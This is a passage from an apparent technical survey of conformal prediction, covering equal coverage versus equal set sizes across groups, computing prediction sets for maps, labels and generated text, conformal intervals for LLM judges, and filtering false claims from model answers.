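| Voices, single | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Voices, by gender | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |

Separate thresholds equalized coverage but made the benefits less equal in all three tasks. Raising coverage for the group that is harder for the model requires giving that group larger sets, which are less help to someone choosing one answer. For photographs of older people, the odds of a correct answer were 8% higher with single-threshold sets than with no set, but 9% lower with age-group thresholds. Neither difference was statistically significant. The ratio also compares the most and least helped groups, so chance alone tends to push it above 1, especially with four age groups. The main evidence is the agreement between the three tasks.

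Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with language models in place of people. Separate thresholds again made benefits less equal in all three tasks, but the size of the effect differed greatly. In the voice task, the ratio rose from 1.11 to 1.79 with models and from 1.01 to 1.28 with people. The models are therefore more reliable for identifying the fairer method than for measuring how much fairer it is. They also added an income task, in which separate thresholds by race increased the average set size from 5.35 to 7.16 labels with almost no change in coverage. Across five methods, benefits tended to be more equal when set sizes were more equal, and less equal when coverage was more equal.

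Both groups of researchers recommend aiming for equal set sizes. Whether that is right depends on how people use the sets. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) compares two decision-makers. One is an expert who always recognises the true label if it is in the set, and the other picks a label from the set at random. With 90% coverage, the expert is right 90% of the time whether the sets have two labels or eight. The random guesser is right 45% of the time with two labels and 11% with eight. Equal coverage is fair to people served by such experts, but equal set sizes matter more when the decision-maker has to guess.

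Average set sizes can also mislead when groups have different mixes of easy and hard cases. For example, if 80% of group A's cases are easy, with sets averaging 2 labels, and the rest are hard, with sets averaging 6, its overall average is 2.8. If 20% of group B's cases are easy, with sets averaging 1.8 labels, and the rest are hard, with sets averaging 5, its overall average is 4.4. Group A has the smaller overall average even though its sets are larger for both easy and hard cases. On the biography task, Gao and colleagues counted 20 comparisons, across occupations and error rates, in which the difference between women and men within an occupation was the reverse of the overall difference. After they reweighted women and men to have similar mixes of cases, only two remained.

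## Computing the set for vectors, images, structures and text

A decision-maker can only use a prediction set if they can see what it contains. A range of marks or a list of eight labels fits on one line. When the output is a weather map or a paragraph of text, the coverage guarantee still holds, but it can be hard to work out what is in the set.

### Testing one output and describing the whole set

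Suppose a model predicts the temperature at each of 10,000 points on a map. A candidate map's score is its root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference from the prediction. If calibration gives a threshold of 1 degree, the prediction set contains every map with a score of at most 1 degree. Testing whether a particular map, such as a rival forecaster's, belongs to the set takes one score calculation. Listing the whole set is impossible, because even with only ten possible temperatures at each point, there would be 10^10,000 maps to test.

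Harris (2026), in *Flow-Based Conformal Predictive Distributions*, points out that without a usable description, such a set can only be used to test individual outputs. We could check whether a rival forecast is in the set, but not find out how hot the airport could get, because that requires the highest temperature at the airport across all the maps in the set.

With this score, the set contains maps in which the entire error falls on one point, so the airport's temperature can differ from its prediction by up to √10,000 = 100 degrees. That range is too wide to be useful. But the set is informative about the average temperature over the whole map, which can differ from its prediction by at most 1 degree.

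### Why full conformal prediction needs more computation

In split-conformal prediction, the score function and threshold are fixed before any candidate output is tested. In full conformal prediction, each candidate changes the fitted model, and with it all n + 1 scores and the threshold, so testing even one candidate requires a refit. Testing a grid of candidates also becomes unmanageable when there are several outputs. For example, a grid with 100 values for each of five numbers would require 10 billion refits.

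A grid has another drawback, which Hong and Nasreddine (2026), in *On some practical challenges of conformal prediction*, consider the most serious. The set computed on the grid is not the full conformal set, so the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to it. Their solution is a score simple enough for exact algebra. To get a two-sided interval, they square the output and add a multiple of the inputs. A candidate y then fits at least as well as the known example i exactly when y² ≤ aᵢ², where aᵢ² is the example's squared output plus a correction for the difference in inputs. The set therefore runs from −a to a, where a is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest of the aᵢ. (Their theorem states a different lower end, which doesn't follow from these inequalities.)

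There is no fitted model, so no refitting is necessary. But the interval is centred on zero for every input, which makes it wide. In their simulation with a linear relationship and a 90% target, the average length was 6.16, compared with 2.18 for split-conformal prediction with least squares. In a second simulation, with a nonlinear relationship and skewed noise, the lengths were 118 and 99. They set one constant in the score using the known outputs but not the new one. This breaks the symmetry that the exact guarantee requires, although the observed coverage was 92% and 90%.

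Most practical shortcuts keep the fitted model and approximate the refit. *Approximating full conformal prediction* (Bhattacharyya, Zhang and Barber, 2026) examines several, including rounding the candidate to the nearest grid value before refitting and adjusting the model by a single step of gradient descent. These shortcuts treat the new example differently from the known ones, so the scores are no longer exchangeable. In simulations with 100 known examples, coverage fell far below its 90% target as the number of input variables approached 100.

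The correction treats the new example and the known ones alike by comparing them in pairs. With 19 known examples, each candidate goes through 19 comparisons. In each comparison, the approximation applies equally to the candidate and the known example, while the other 18 examples enter the model as usual. A higher score indicates a poorer fit. At a 10% error rate, the method rejects a candidate that has the higher score in at least 18 comparisons.

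At most three of the 20 players in a full tournament can win 18 games. Three players reach 18 if each beats all 17 others and they win one game each among themselves. Any four players average at most 17.5 wins, with 1.5 from the six games among themselves and at most 16 against the other players. The true example is equally likely to be any of the 20 players, so the method rejects it with probability at most 15%. In general, the error rate is at most 2α.

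If we also assume that no single example affects the scores much, slightly enlarged sets have coverage close to 1 − α. On data about diabetes patients, the correction raised the coverage of the rounding shortcut from 88.8% to 90.1% and the average length from 2.82 to 2.89. But it usually takes about n times as much computation as the shortcut. Split-conformal prediction guarantees 1 − α coverage with a single fit, so the tournament is worth considering mainly when data are too scarce to hold any out.

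### Balls, boxes and ellipsoids

Suppose the expert gives each answer two marks, one for content and one for language, and the model predicts both. The output y is now a pair of numbers, and we can combine the two errors in several natural ways.

The Euclidean norm, ‖y − f(x)‖, is the straight-line distance between the true pair and the predicted pair. With this score, the prediction set is a disc of radius q around the prediction, or a ball if there are more than two outputs. If the score is instead the larger of the two absolute errors, the set is a square with sides of length 2q, or a box in higher dimensions.

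A disc of radius q fits inside a square with sides of length 2q, but this doesn't make the disc the smaller set, because each score has its own threshold. Suppose the two errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 4 marks, and there are plenty of calibration data. For 90% coverage:

- The disc needs a radius of 8.58 marks and has an area of 231.
- The square needs sides of 15.59 marks and has an area of 243.

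The gap grows with the number of outputs. With ten independent normal errors, the box has about 4.6 times the volume of the ball, because the normal density depends only on the distance from the centre and the corners of the box are far away. For some other errors the box is smaller. If two errors are each equally likely to be anywhere between −8 and 8 marks, the square has an area of 230 and the disc 250.

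Both shapes waste space when errors are correlated. An expert in a generous mood may raise both marks together, in which case the content mark is rarely far above its prediction while the language mark is far below. The remedy is to scale the errors by their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each error varies and how they vary together:

s(x, y) = √((y − f(x))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − f(x))).

The inverse image is an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions, stretched in the directions where errors tend to be large. If the two normal errors have a correlation of 0.8, an ellipse with an area of 139 gives 90% coverage, compared with 256 for the disc.

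The exact guarantee holds if Σ comes from data outside the calibration set. *Adaptive inference with random ellipsoids through Conformal Conditional Linear Expectation* avoids the extra data split by estimating the covariance from the calibration examples and the candidate output together. This applies full conformal prediction to the covariance alone, while the predictive model stays fixed. Unlike most full conformal sets, the resulting set has an exact formula, and it is again an ellipsoid.

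The method also estimates how the errors depend on the input, so it can shift the ellipsoid's centre if the model is biased. If the inputs and errors jointly follow an elliptical distribution, such as the normal, the ellipsoid has at most the volume of the ordinary ball when there is enough data. One version of the score sometimes produces an empty set; the other never does, but sometimes produces the whole space, with a probability that goes to zero as the calibration set grows.

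### Bands for curves and maps

The band from the earlier example of daily temperature curves also works for maps. If the threshold for the largest error at any point is 4 degrees, the set contains every map whose temperatures, including the airport's, are all within 4 degrees of their predictions. Two maps, one of the lower limits and one of the upper limits, describe the set completely.

A band is easy to draw, but most of the maps inside it are unrealistic as weather. The temperature could jump from the lower limit to the upper limit between neighbouring points and back again at the next. Most maps inside the ball of root-mean-square errors are unrealistic too. *Locally Adaptive Conformal Inference for Operator Models* criticises norm-based scores because their regions are essentially spherical, although real errors vary smoothly over space and time.

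That paper's alternative computes many weighted sums of the errors, each with its own random weights. It compares each sum with the corresponding sums for calibration examples that have similar inputs, and scores the candidate function by its most unusual sum. The prediction set contains every function whose sums all fall within the resulting limits, which can follow the pattern of the errors more closely than a sphere can. Testing a function is still quick, but the set is unbounded in some directions, because a map of 10,000 temperatures can change enormously without changing any of the 50 sums.

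### Lists of labels

When the possible labels form a finite list, the computer can find the prediction set by checking each label, without working out the shape of a region. An image classifier with 1,000 classes produces all its probabilities in one run, and the computer then compares the 1,000 scores with the threshold.

Scoring every possible label becomes impractical when a label has several parts. A number plate with six characters, each a letter or a digit, has about 2.2 billion possible values. If the score of a plate is the largest of its six character scores, the prediction set can be stored as six lists of characters, one for each position, and it contains every plate formed by taking one character from each list. For example, if four lists contain one character, one contains two and one contains three, the set contains six plates. A score based on the probability of the whole plate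 doesn't split up in this way. But if the model treats the characters as independent, a program can generate plates in decreasing order of probability and stop at the threshold, which is quick when the set is small.

### Moving points to the boundary

Many scores have no convenient formula for their inverse image. For differentiable scores, Harris proposes finding points on the boundary of the set, where the score equals q exactly. The method starts from any output y and moves it according to the equation

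dy/dt = −λ (s(y) − q) ∇s(y)/‖∇s(y)‖².

Here the input x is fixed, t is time, and λ is a positive constant that sets the speed. The gradient ∇s(y) points in the direction that raises the score fastest. A point with a score above q therefore moves in the direction that lowers its score, and a point with a score below q moves in the direction that raises it. Harris calls this a nonconformity flow. It requires no further training.

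By the chain rule, the score changes at a rate of ∇s(y) · dy/dt. Substituting the equation cancels the gradient and leaves −λ(s(y) − q), so the distance from the threshold shrinks exponentially:

s(y(t)) − q = (s(y(0)) − q) e^(−λt).

Suppose the model predicts marks of 72 for content and 60 for language, the score is the Euclidean distance from the prediction, and the threshold is 10. A point that starts at (92, 60) has a score of 20. It moves straight towards the prediction, slows as it approaches the circle of radius 10 around the prediction, and converges to (82, 60). With λ = 9.2, the gap between its score and the threshold falls from 10 to 0.001 in one unit of time. This rate doesn't depend on the number of outputs, although computing the gradient takes longer with more outputs.

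The result requires that the path exists for all t and that the gradient is never zero away from the boundary. A squared distance, for example, has a zero gradient at the prediction. The equation would divide by zero there, so a point that starts at the prediction has no defined path. The formula also guarantees only that the score converges. The point converges too if the gradient's length eventually stays above some positive number m. From then on, its distance to its limit is at most |s(y(0)) − q| e^(−λt)/m.

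For most score functions in Harris's experiments, 20 computational steps brought the scores to within one millionth of the threshold. The exceptions were the sum of absolute errors and a score based on nearest neighbours, neither of which is smooth.

The flow produces examples from the boundary rather than a complete description of it. Points follow the gradient, so they reach only the parts of the boundary along their paths, and Harris acknowledges that some regions may remain unexplored. The wettest of 1,000 boundary maps therefore gives only a lower limit on the maximum rainfall in the set, which could be much higher. Starting from real calibration outputs makes the examples more realistic but probably less varied. Harris describes a way to push the points apart along the boundary, which spreads them more widely but doesn't guarantee that they reach every region.

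Drawing a band around boundary examples doesn't preserve coverage either. In four tests on curves, these bands had coverage between 65% and 89%, against a target of 90%. Widening them by an amount calibrated on held-out data raised coverage to about 90%. When the model's predictions were biased in one direction, the widened bands had a median width of 1.30, compared with 2.35 and 2.45 for two existing methods.

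One can also choose the error rate at random each time and collect the resulting boundary points, which form a probability distribution that assigns each conformal set a probability matching its confidence level. Infinitely many distributions have this property, so the probabilities of other events, such as more than 50 millimetres of rain in one town, are not guaranteed. Harris compared these distributions with six other methods on five tasks, and they were closest to the truth on three, by a standard measure of distance between distributions.

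An experiment with hurricane tracks shows how much the choice of score matters. At very low error rates, Euclidean distance gave nonsensical boundary tracks, while a score that accounted for speed, curvature and wind conditions gave plausible ones.

### Sets that people can describe

A prediction set can also be short enough to list but hard to understand. *Conformal Structured Prediction* (Zhang, Li and Bastani, 2024) gives the example of an image whose set contains "balance beam", "horizontal bar" and "parallel bars". Someone who knows little about gymnastics would find "gymnastic apparatus" clearer. The paper's method returns only sets that have a short description of this kind.

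The user supplies a hierarchy in which each general label covers several specific ones, and a limit m on the number of labels in the description. For each input, the method selects at most m labels, general or specific, that together cover a predicted probability of at least τ and as few specific labels as possible. Selecting them means solving an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables are whole numbers. Calibration sets τ.

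The same approach works for other structures. A set of years can be written as a few intervals, and a set of three-digit numbers can be written as "12" followed by any digit. A program with holes can represent every program made by filling them.

With this restriction, a set at a higher τ may not contain the sets at lower τ. Suppose a classifier gives "beagle" a probability of 0.3, "poodle" 0.3 and "tabby" 0.4, and the description may use only one label. With τ = 0.4, the best description is "tabby". With τ = 0.5, it is "dog", which covers 0.6. With τ = 0.7, it is "animal". If the animal is a tabby, the first and third sets contain the true label but the second does not. No fixed score with a single threshold can produce these three sets, so they are not inverse images of the usual kind.

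Zhang and colleagues therefore test a fixed list of values of τ, starting with the highest, which gives the largest sets. They count the calibration examples that each value misses, stop at the first value that fails, and use the one before it. To guarantee coverage of at least 1 − α with confidence 1 − δ, a value passes only if the probability of seeing that few misses would be below δ if the true error rate were α. With 100 calibration examples, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, a value passes if it misses at most three. The procedure can choose an invalid value, one with a true error rate above α, only if the first invalid value on the list passes its test. The probability of that is below δ, so the procedure needs no correction for the number of values tested.

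The other test, for ordinary average coverage, allows one miss too many. It accepts up to (n + 1)α calibration misses, but the rank argument holds only if the number of misses plus one stays within that limit. With 19 examples and a 10% error rate, the test would accept two misses, and coverage could be only 85%, even for sets that grow steadily. This mistake matters little with thousands of examples and is easy to correct.

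Requiring a simple description can make the prediction set much larger. One test question asked when a building called 7 Lincoln Square was completed, and the correct answer was 1979. The ordinary conformal set contained six separate years between 1979 and 2019. At a 10% error rate, the set described with up to four intervals was 1979, 1997, 2007 and 2015 to 2019, or eight years. With only one interval, it ran from 1979 to 2019, or 41 years. The model, Llama-3.1-70B, answered only about a third of these date questions correctly, so its probability was spread over many distant years. With a more accurate model, the restriction would probably enlarge the set less.

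Den Hengst, Blin and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Conformal Classification*, object that the integer program becomes slow for large hierarchies and that the method can find the best τ only if it is on the list. They instead calibrate many versions of the classifier, each using a different mix of general and specific labels that together cover every specific label. For a new input, they choose the version whose set minimizes the number of labels in the description plus a penalty for each specific label covered. Choosing a version after calibration would normally reduce coverage, so they adjust for it with a multiple-testing procedure.

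This approach also scales poorly. A hierarchy that splits in two at every level has 458,330 such mixtures for 32 specific labels and about 210 billion for 64. For large hierarchies, den Hengst and colleagues use only one mixture per level, which preserves coverage but may miss the best description.

Another option is to design the sets so that they never shrink as their parameter increases. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) does this for hierarchies in which a label can have several parents, where restricting the set to the descendants of a single label can break the nesting. Nested sets correspond to an ordinary score, so they are again inverse images.

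### Why text needs sampling

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about 10^94 possible answers of 20 tokens. A language model can compute the probability of any one of them, so it is easy to check whether a given answer is in the prediction set, but no computer could list the whole set. A complete list would be of little use anyway, because it would contain countless rewordings of the same answer.

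Open-ended questions also rarely have a single correct output. A summary can be good without matching the expert's summary word for word. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, therefore changed the goal. Their sets should contain at least one acceptable answer, as judged by a rule that the user chooses. To build them, they draw answers from the language model one at a time:

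1. Draw a new answer.
2. Reject it if its estimated quality is too low or if it is too similar to an answer already in the set. Otherwise add it.
3. Stop if the estimated confidence in the whole set is high enough, or if the number of draws has reached a fixed budget. Otherwise draw again.

Quality, similarity and confidence each have their own threshold, so sorting one list of scores can't set all three. Quach and colleagues try many combinations of thresholds on the calibration prompts. For each combination, they count the prompts for which the final set contains no acceptable answer, and calculate how likely so few failures would be if the true failure rate were above the allowed rate.

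Suppose the limit is 20% and a combination fails on 12 of 100 calibration prompts. If the true failure rate were 20%, the probability of 12 or fewer failures would be 2.5%. The combination would therefore pass at 95% confidence if it were the only one tested. If ten combinations were tested, the simplest correction for multiple tests would require a probability below 0.5% for each, which allows at most nine failures. Quach and colleagues use a more efficient correction. They first pick out promising combinations on part of the calibration data, then test them in order on the rest. They choose a passing combination that gives small sets and wastes few draws.

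This method guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ over the choice of calibration data, that at least a share 1 − α of new sets contain an acceptable answer. Unlike the ordinary conformal guarantee, which requires only exchangeability, this one assumes that the prompts are drawn independently from one distribution.

Membership in these sets depends on the other draws as well as on the prompt and the answer, so the sets are no longer inverse images. An answer with very high probability under the model is missing from the set if it is never drawn. The same answer may enter the set on one run and be rejected on the next because a similar answer was drawn first.

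### When no draw is acceptable

Sampling can cover only what the model can produce within the budget. Suppose 80% of prompts are easy, with a 50% chance that each draw is acceptable, and 20% are hard, with a 2% chance. The table shows how often at least one draw is acceptable, assuming the draws for each prompt are independent.

| Draws | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
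| 5 | 97% | 10% | 79% |
| 20 | 100% | 33% | 87% |
| 35 | 100% | 51% | 90% |
| 149 | 100% | 95% | 99% |

Across all prompts, 40% of draws are acceptable, but reaching 90% coverage takes 35 draws, almost all of them needed for the hard prompts. If every prompt had the average success rate, five draws would be enough. A good stopping rule saves draws on the easy prompts, but it can't raise coverage above what the full budget achieves.

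With a budget of 20 draws, no combination of thresholds can truly reach 90% in this example. The calibration tests will usually reject them all, and the method then abstains from the task. This protection applies to the task as a whole, not to individual prompts. If calibration succeeds but the model produces nothing acceptable for a particular prompt, the user receives an empty set if the quality limit rejects every draw, and otherwise a set of wrong answers with no warning.

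Quach and colleagues tested the method with a budget of 20 draws, 95% confidence and 100 repetitions on three tasks:

- For chest X-ray reports, they fine-tuned a model based on GPT-2. A report was acceptable if another model extracted exactly the same 14 labels from it as from the radiologist's report.
- For news summaries, they fine-tuned a version of T5, and a summary was acceptable if its wording overlapped enough with a human summary.
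- For trivia questions, they used LLaMA-13B and required an exact match with a reference answer.

The average failure rate never exceeded its limit and was often close to it. The baseline drew the same number of answers for every prompt and kept them all. On trivia questions, rules that used the model's own probabilities gave sets less than half as large as the baseline's, averaged over the range of achievable limits. On the two tasks with longer texts, these rules gave sets about as large as the baseline's. Stopping once the best answer in the set was probable enough generally wasted the fewest draws.

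All three models are far weaker than current ones, so the number of draws they needed is a poor guide to how many a newer model would need. The guarantee also covers only what the rule counts as acceptable, and a rule based on shared wording with a human summary can accept a summary that gets a crucial fact wrong.

### Calibrating the number of draws

A simpler method brings back the ordinary rank argument. The score for each calibration prompt is the number of draws up to and including the first acceptable answer, or infinity if no answer within the budget is acceptable. The usual threshold q is the number of answers to draw for a new prompt. The inverse image is the set of counts from 1 to q, and the answers on those draws form the prediction set.

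Suppose the budget is 20 draws and there are 19 calibration prompts. Seven prompts need one draw, four need two, two need three, and the other six need 4, 5, 6, 8, 13 and more than 20. At a 10% error rate, the threshold is the 18th smallest count of draws, so the user draws 13 answers for every new prompt. At 5%, the threshold is infinite, so the budget is too small for the guarantee.

Thirteen answers are far too many for most prompts, since more than half of the calibration prompts needed only one or two. A model that predicts the count from the prompt can reduce the number of unneeded answers. The score could be the actual count divided by the predicted count, as the scaled residual divides an error by its typical size. Generative Prediction Sets, a method from 2025, also applies conformal regression to the number of draws needed.

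Whether a set of 13 answers is useful depends on how easily the user can recognise an acceptable one. A programmer can run 13 candidate programs through tests and keep one that passes. A patient has no such test for 13 different X-ray reports, and even a radiologist might find it quicker to write a new report than to check them all. Quach and colleagues offer a separate calibration step that picks out individual sentences likely to be correct, which is a different guarantee from having one acceptable report in the set.

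## Which quantity the set covers

The guarantee applies to whatever quantity the analyst scored on the calibration data. For example, with the chosen probability, a set of sampled texts contains at least one acceptable answer, and a set of marks contains the expert's mark.

In the marking example, that quantity is one expert's mark, not the average of several experts' marks or the answer's true quality. Suppose the model's prediction and each expert's mark differ from the true quality by independent normal errors, with a standard deviation of 3 marks for the prediction and 4 for each expert. With plenty of calibration data, a 90% interval extends 8.2 marks either side of the prediction for one expert's mark, 6.2 for the average of three experts' marks and 4.9 for the true quality. The interval for the average contains a single expert's mark only 79% of the time.

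The interval for a single mark contains the answer's quality 99% of the time, but only because the experts in this example are right on average. Suppose instead that they give every answer 8 marks too few, and the model has learned to do the same. The interval still contains the expert's mark 90% of the time, but the quality only 53%. You can't detect this from the calibration data, because they contain only the experts' marks.

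Sometimes measuring the right target only takes more marking. A teacher who wants to cover the average of three experts' marks can ask three experts to mark each calibration answer. One expert can still mark the training answers, because an inaccurate model doesn't reduce coverage.

### Ratings by language-model judges

Developers often use a language model instead of human raters to rate other models' texts. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts conformal intervals around such ratings. It uses the probabilities the judge model gives to each rating from 1 to 5 to predict human ratings. For summaries, the target was the average of three human ratings. A 90% interval from 3.5 to 4.5 is therefore meant to cover that average, and a fourth person's rating could easily fall outside it.

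One study compared nine conformal methods over 30 random splits, using half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing. R2CCP, one of the best, treats predicting a number as choosing among many small ranges. When GPT-4o mini judged 1,600 news summaries, R2CCP's intervals had coverage between 89% and 91%. Their average width was 0.69 points for factual consistency but 2.62 for coherence, on a scale only 4 points long. An interval that wide is of little use for deciding whether a summary is coherent.

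On four sets of about 200 reasoning problems each, many of the methods fell short of their target coverage. The lowest coverage with the same judge was 69%. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the small samples led to poor calibration. Sample size can't be the whole explanation, because the conformal guarantee holds for small samples, and chance would move an average over 30 splits by only about a percentage point. Some of the methods probably used the calibration data in a way that violates the assumptions of the rank argument.

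Human ratings, and averages of three of them, can take only certain values, so Sheng and colleagues also moved each end of every interval inwards or outwards to the nearest possible rating. This can't lower coverage, and it raised one method's coverage on a reasoning dataset from 86.0% to 95.5%.

The middle of the interval was also a better estimate of the human rating than the judge's own rating. For fluency, the average error fell from 1.98 points to 0.49. The comparison favors the method because, unlike the judge, it had learned from human ratings. It mostly removed a consistent difference between the judge's ratings and the human ones. If people underrate some style of writing, the intervals will be too low for that style as well.

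Judges also apply rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) scores the judge's verdict on each criterion against a gold label for that criterion, so the guarantee applies to each criterion separately. With ten criteria at 90% coverage each, every response could have one miss, and then no response would have all ten sets right. Covering all ten with 90% probability requires either 99% coverage for each or a score that combines them.

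### One score for many errors

When errors are combined into one score, the coverage claim changes, and the new claim depends heavily on how they are combined. Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026) studied this in radiotherapy in *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*. Their model uses a scan and an outline of the organs to predict the radiation dose that a reference treatment plan gives each voxel, a small cube of the patient's body.

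It would be tempting to pool the voxel errors of all calibration patients, which gives an enormous calibration set. But voxels from one patient resemble each other, so they aren't exchangeable with voxels from a new patient. Brodeur and colleagues therefore gave each patient one score, in two versions:

- The largest error at any voxel. The intervals then contain the dose at every voxel of a new patient at once, with at least 90% probability.
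- The 90% quantile of the patient's voxel errors. The intervals then contain the dose for at least 90% of the new patient's voxels, with at least 90% probability.

If a patient's ten voxels have errors of 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 20 gray (the unit of radiation dose), the first score is 20 and the second is 5.

The model was trained on 200 patients with head and neck cancer. Another 100 patients were split evenly between calibration and testing, 25 times. Both versions met their own targets, covering 91% and 90% of patients. The table gives the median interval width in gray (Gy), on a scale from 0 to 80.

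| Patient score | Organs at risk | Tumour targets | Rest of body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error, one threshold | 56.1 | 45.5 | 43.9 |
| Largest error, threshold for each region | 36.5 | 24.8 | 43.9 |
| 90% quantile, one threshold | 17.9 | 17.9 | 17.7 |
| 90% quantile, threshold for each region | 15.4 | 8.6 | 19.2 |

Brodeur and colleagues warn against reading the narrower intervals as more efficient, because the two scores give different guarantees. The largest error depends on one voxel, so a single bad prediction widens every interval, but the guarantee also applies to any voxel the doctor picks in advance. The quantile score ignores the worst tenth of voxels, wherever they are, so an organ that takes up less than a tenth of the body could lie entirely in that tenth. This didn't happen in the tests, where average voxel coverage was above 90% in every region, but the single-threshold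 guarantee doesn't rule it out.

Separate thresholds guarantee 90% voxel coverage within each region, again with 90% probability. The three guarantees might fail for different patients, so the probability that all three hold is at least 70%.

Dividing each error by the disagreement among 16 copies of the model also had opposite effects on the two scores. It narrowed the intervals in the rest of the body from 19.2 to 12.6 gray with separate quantile thresholds, but widened the intervals for organs at risk to the full 80 gray with the largest error and a single threshold. The intervals widened because one voxel where the copies predicted nearly the same wrong dose could give a patient a very large score.

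Even a perfect guarantee about the reference plan may not be what the doctor needs. Brodeur and colleagues describe patients for whom either of two salivary glands can be spared by giving the other a higher dose. Both plans are acceptable, so the interval at each gland must include low and high doses. The set then also contains a plan that gives both glands a high dose, which no doctor would accept. Brodeur and colleagues recommend that future work target clinically meaningful properties of the whole plan instead of doses at single voxels.

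### Filtering false claims

A long answer from a language model may contain twenty claims, two of them false. Sampling more answers doesn't help much if each contains a mistake. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) proposed deleting doubtful claims until the rest are probably all true.

One method splits a language model's answer into separate claims, estimates the model's confidence in each, and keeps only the claims whose confidence is above a threshold. The score of a calibration answer is the highest confidence of any false claim in it, because that is the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. Suppose an answer has five claims with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and the third and fifth are false. Its score is 0.70. An answer with no false claims gets the lowest possible score.

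The threshold q is the usual order statistic of these scores. All the claims left in a new answer are true exactly when the answer's score is at most q, and the rank argument shows that this has probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee therefore covers the event that all remaining claims are true. With a threshold of 0.70, the filter would also delete the true claim with a confidence of 0.60, which the guarantee allows.

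Mohri and Hashimoto connect this to ordinary prediction sets by treating a statement as the set of all more detailed statements that imply it. For example, "The bridge opened in May 1932" allows fewer possibilities than "the bridge opened in the 1930s". Deleting or weakening claims enlarges the set until it contains the truth. An empty answer allows everything, so the method can always reach its target.

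Filtering GPT-4's answers raised the share that were entirely correct from 30% to 80% for biographies, from 78% to 93% for factual questions and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems. The filtered answers kept most of their claims.

Later results are less encouraging. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, filtered answers from GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B after the models searched Wikipedia for evidence. For each combination of model and dataset, they used 60 questions and split them 100 times into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. The table shows what remained at a 95% target.

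| Model and dataset | Answers not empty | Claims kept | Non-empty answers with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 39% | 27% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 21% | 12% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 60% | 39% | 95% |

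An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. For GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, about 98% of the filtered answers had no unsupported claim, well above the target, but 83% of them were blank. Among the non-blank answers, 89% had no unsupported claim, compared with 65% without filtering, so the filter did help, but it removed most answers entirely.

Part of that loss may come from the set-up. With 30 calibration questions and a 95% target, the threshold is the largest of the 30 scores, so one false claim with a high score sets the threshold for every question. The score measured how similar a claim was to the retrieved passages, so a false claim could score high if, for example, it matched a passage in everything but the year.

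What the guarantee covers also depends on how claims are judged "true". In Rehman and Yeh's experiment, each model judged whether its own claims had support, so the guarantee is about that model's verdicts. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) counts a claim as correct if its factuality score, which may come from another model, reaches a fixed level, so changing that level changes what the guarantee covers.

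In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same problem of empty answers at high targets with several families of open models. They therefore also measured whether a filtered answer still contained enough correct information to answer the question. Filtering only deletes content, so it can never improve an answer by this measure. Small models trained to check whether a text supports a claim scored claims at least as well as large language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

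They also tested what happens when the claims change after calibration. Calibrating on claims written by GPT-4 and then filtering another model's answers could push factuality below its target, most clearly in mathematics. Replacing some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones also pushed factuality below the target. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration data restored the target, but filtering then left many more answers empty.

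In a reasoning task, a list of true claims may still be useless. If the filter deletes the second step of a proof and keeps the third, the reader can't check the third. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a stricter target called coherent factuality, in which the earlier steps must support each remaining claim. The method draws a graph of how the claims depend on each other, and keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims it depends on.

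### From a miss probability to an expected loss

If a filter must remove every false claim, missing one small error counts as the same failure as missing ten large ones. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) replaces the probability of a miss with the expected value of a loss, which can count a result as partly wrong.

Suppose a program lists the objects in a photograph, and the loss is the share of objects it leaves out. A setting λ controls how cautious the program is, and a higher λ gives a longer list. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration example i, and B the largest possible loss. The method chooses the smallest λ for which

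(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new example is then at most α. With 19 photographs, B = 1 and α = 10%, the calibration losses can add up to at most 1. The program could miss a quarter of the objects in each of four photographs, or all the objects in one. If the loss is 1 for any miss and 0 otherwise, the formula allows one miss in 19, which gives the ordinary conformal threshold.

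The proof resembles the rank argument. If we also knew the new example's loss, we could choose the smallest λ at which all n + 1 losses average at most α. Each example is equally likely to be the new one, so the new example's expected loss at that λ is at most α. We don't know the new loss, so the formula uses its largest possible value, B. This can only make λ larger, which never increases the loss, so the bound still holds.

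Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tested this on images of polyps, with a limit of 10% on the average share of polyp pixels missed. With 1,000 calibration images, the average share missed over 1,000 random splits was 9.9%. On photographs of everyday objects, with 4,000 calibration images and the same limit, it was 10.0%.

An average missed share of 10% could mean that the program misses a tenth of every polyp, or that it misses one polyp in ten completely. The difference matters greatly to a surgeon. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an average of at most a exceeds t with probability at most a/t, so the program misses more than half of a polyp at most 20% of the time. The quantile score for radiotherapy instead allows one patient in ten to have any number of missed voxels and the others to have up to 10%, so the average missed share could be as high as 19%.

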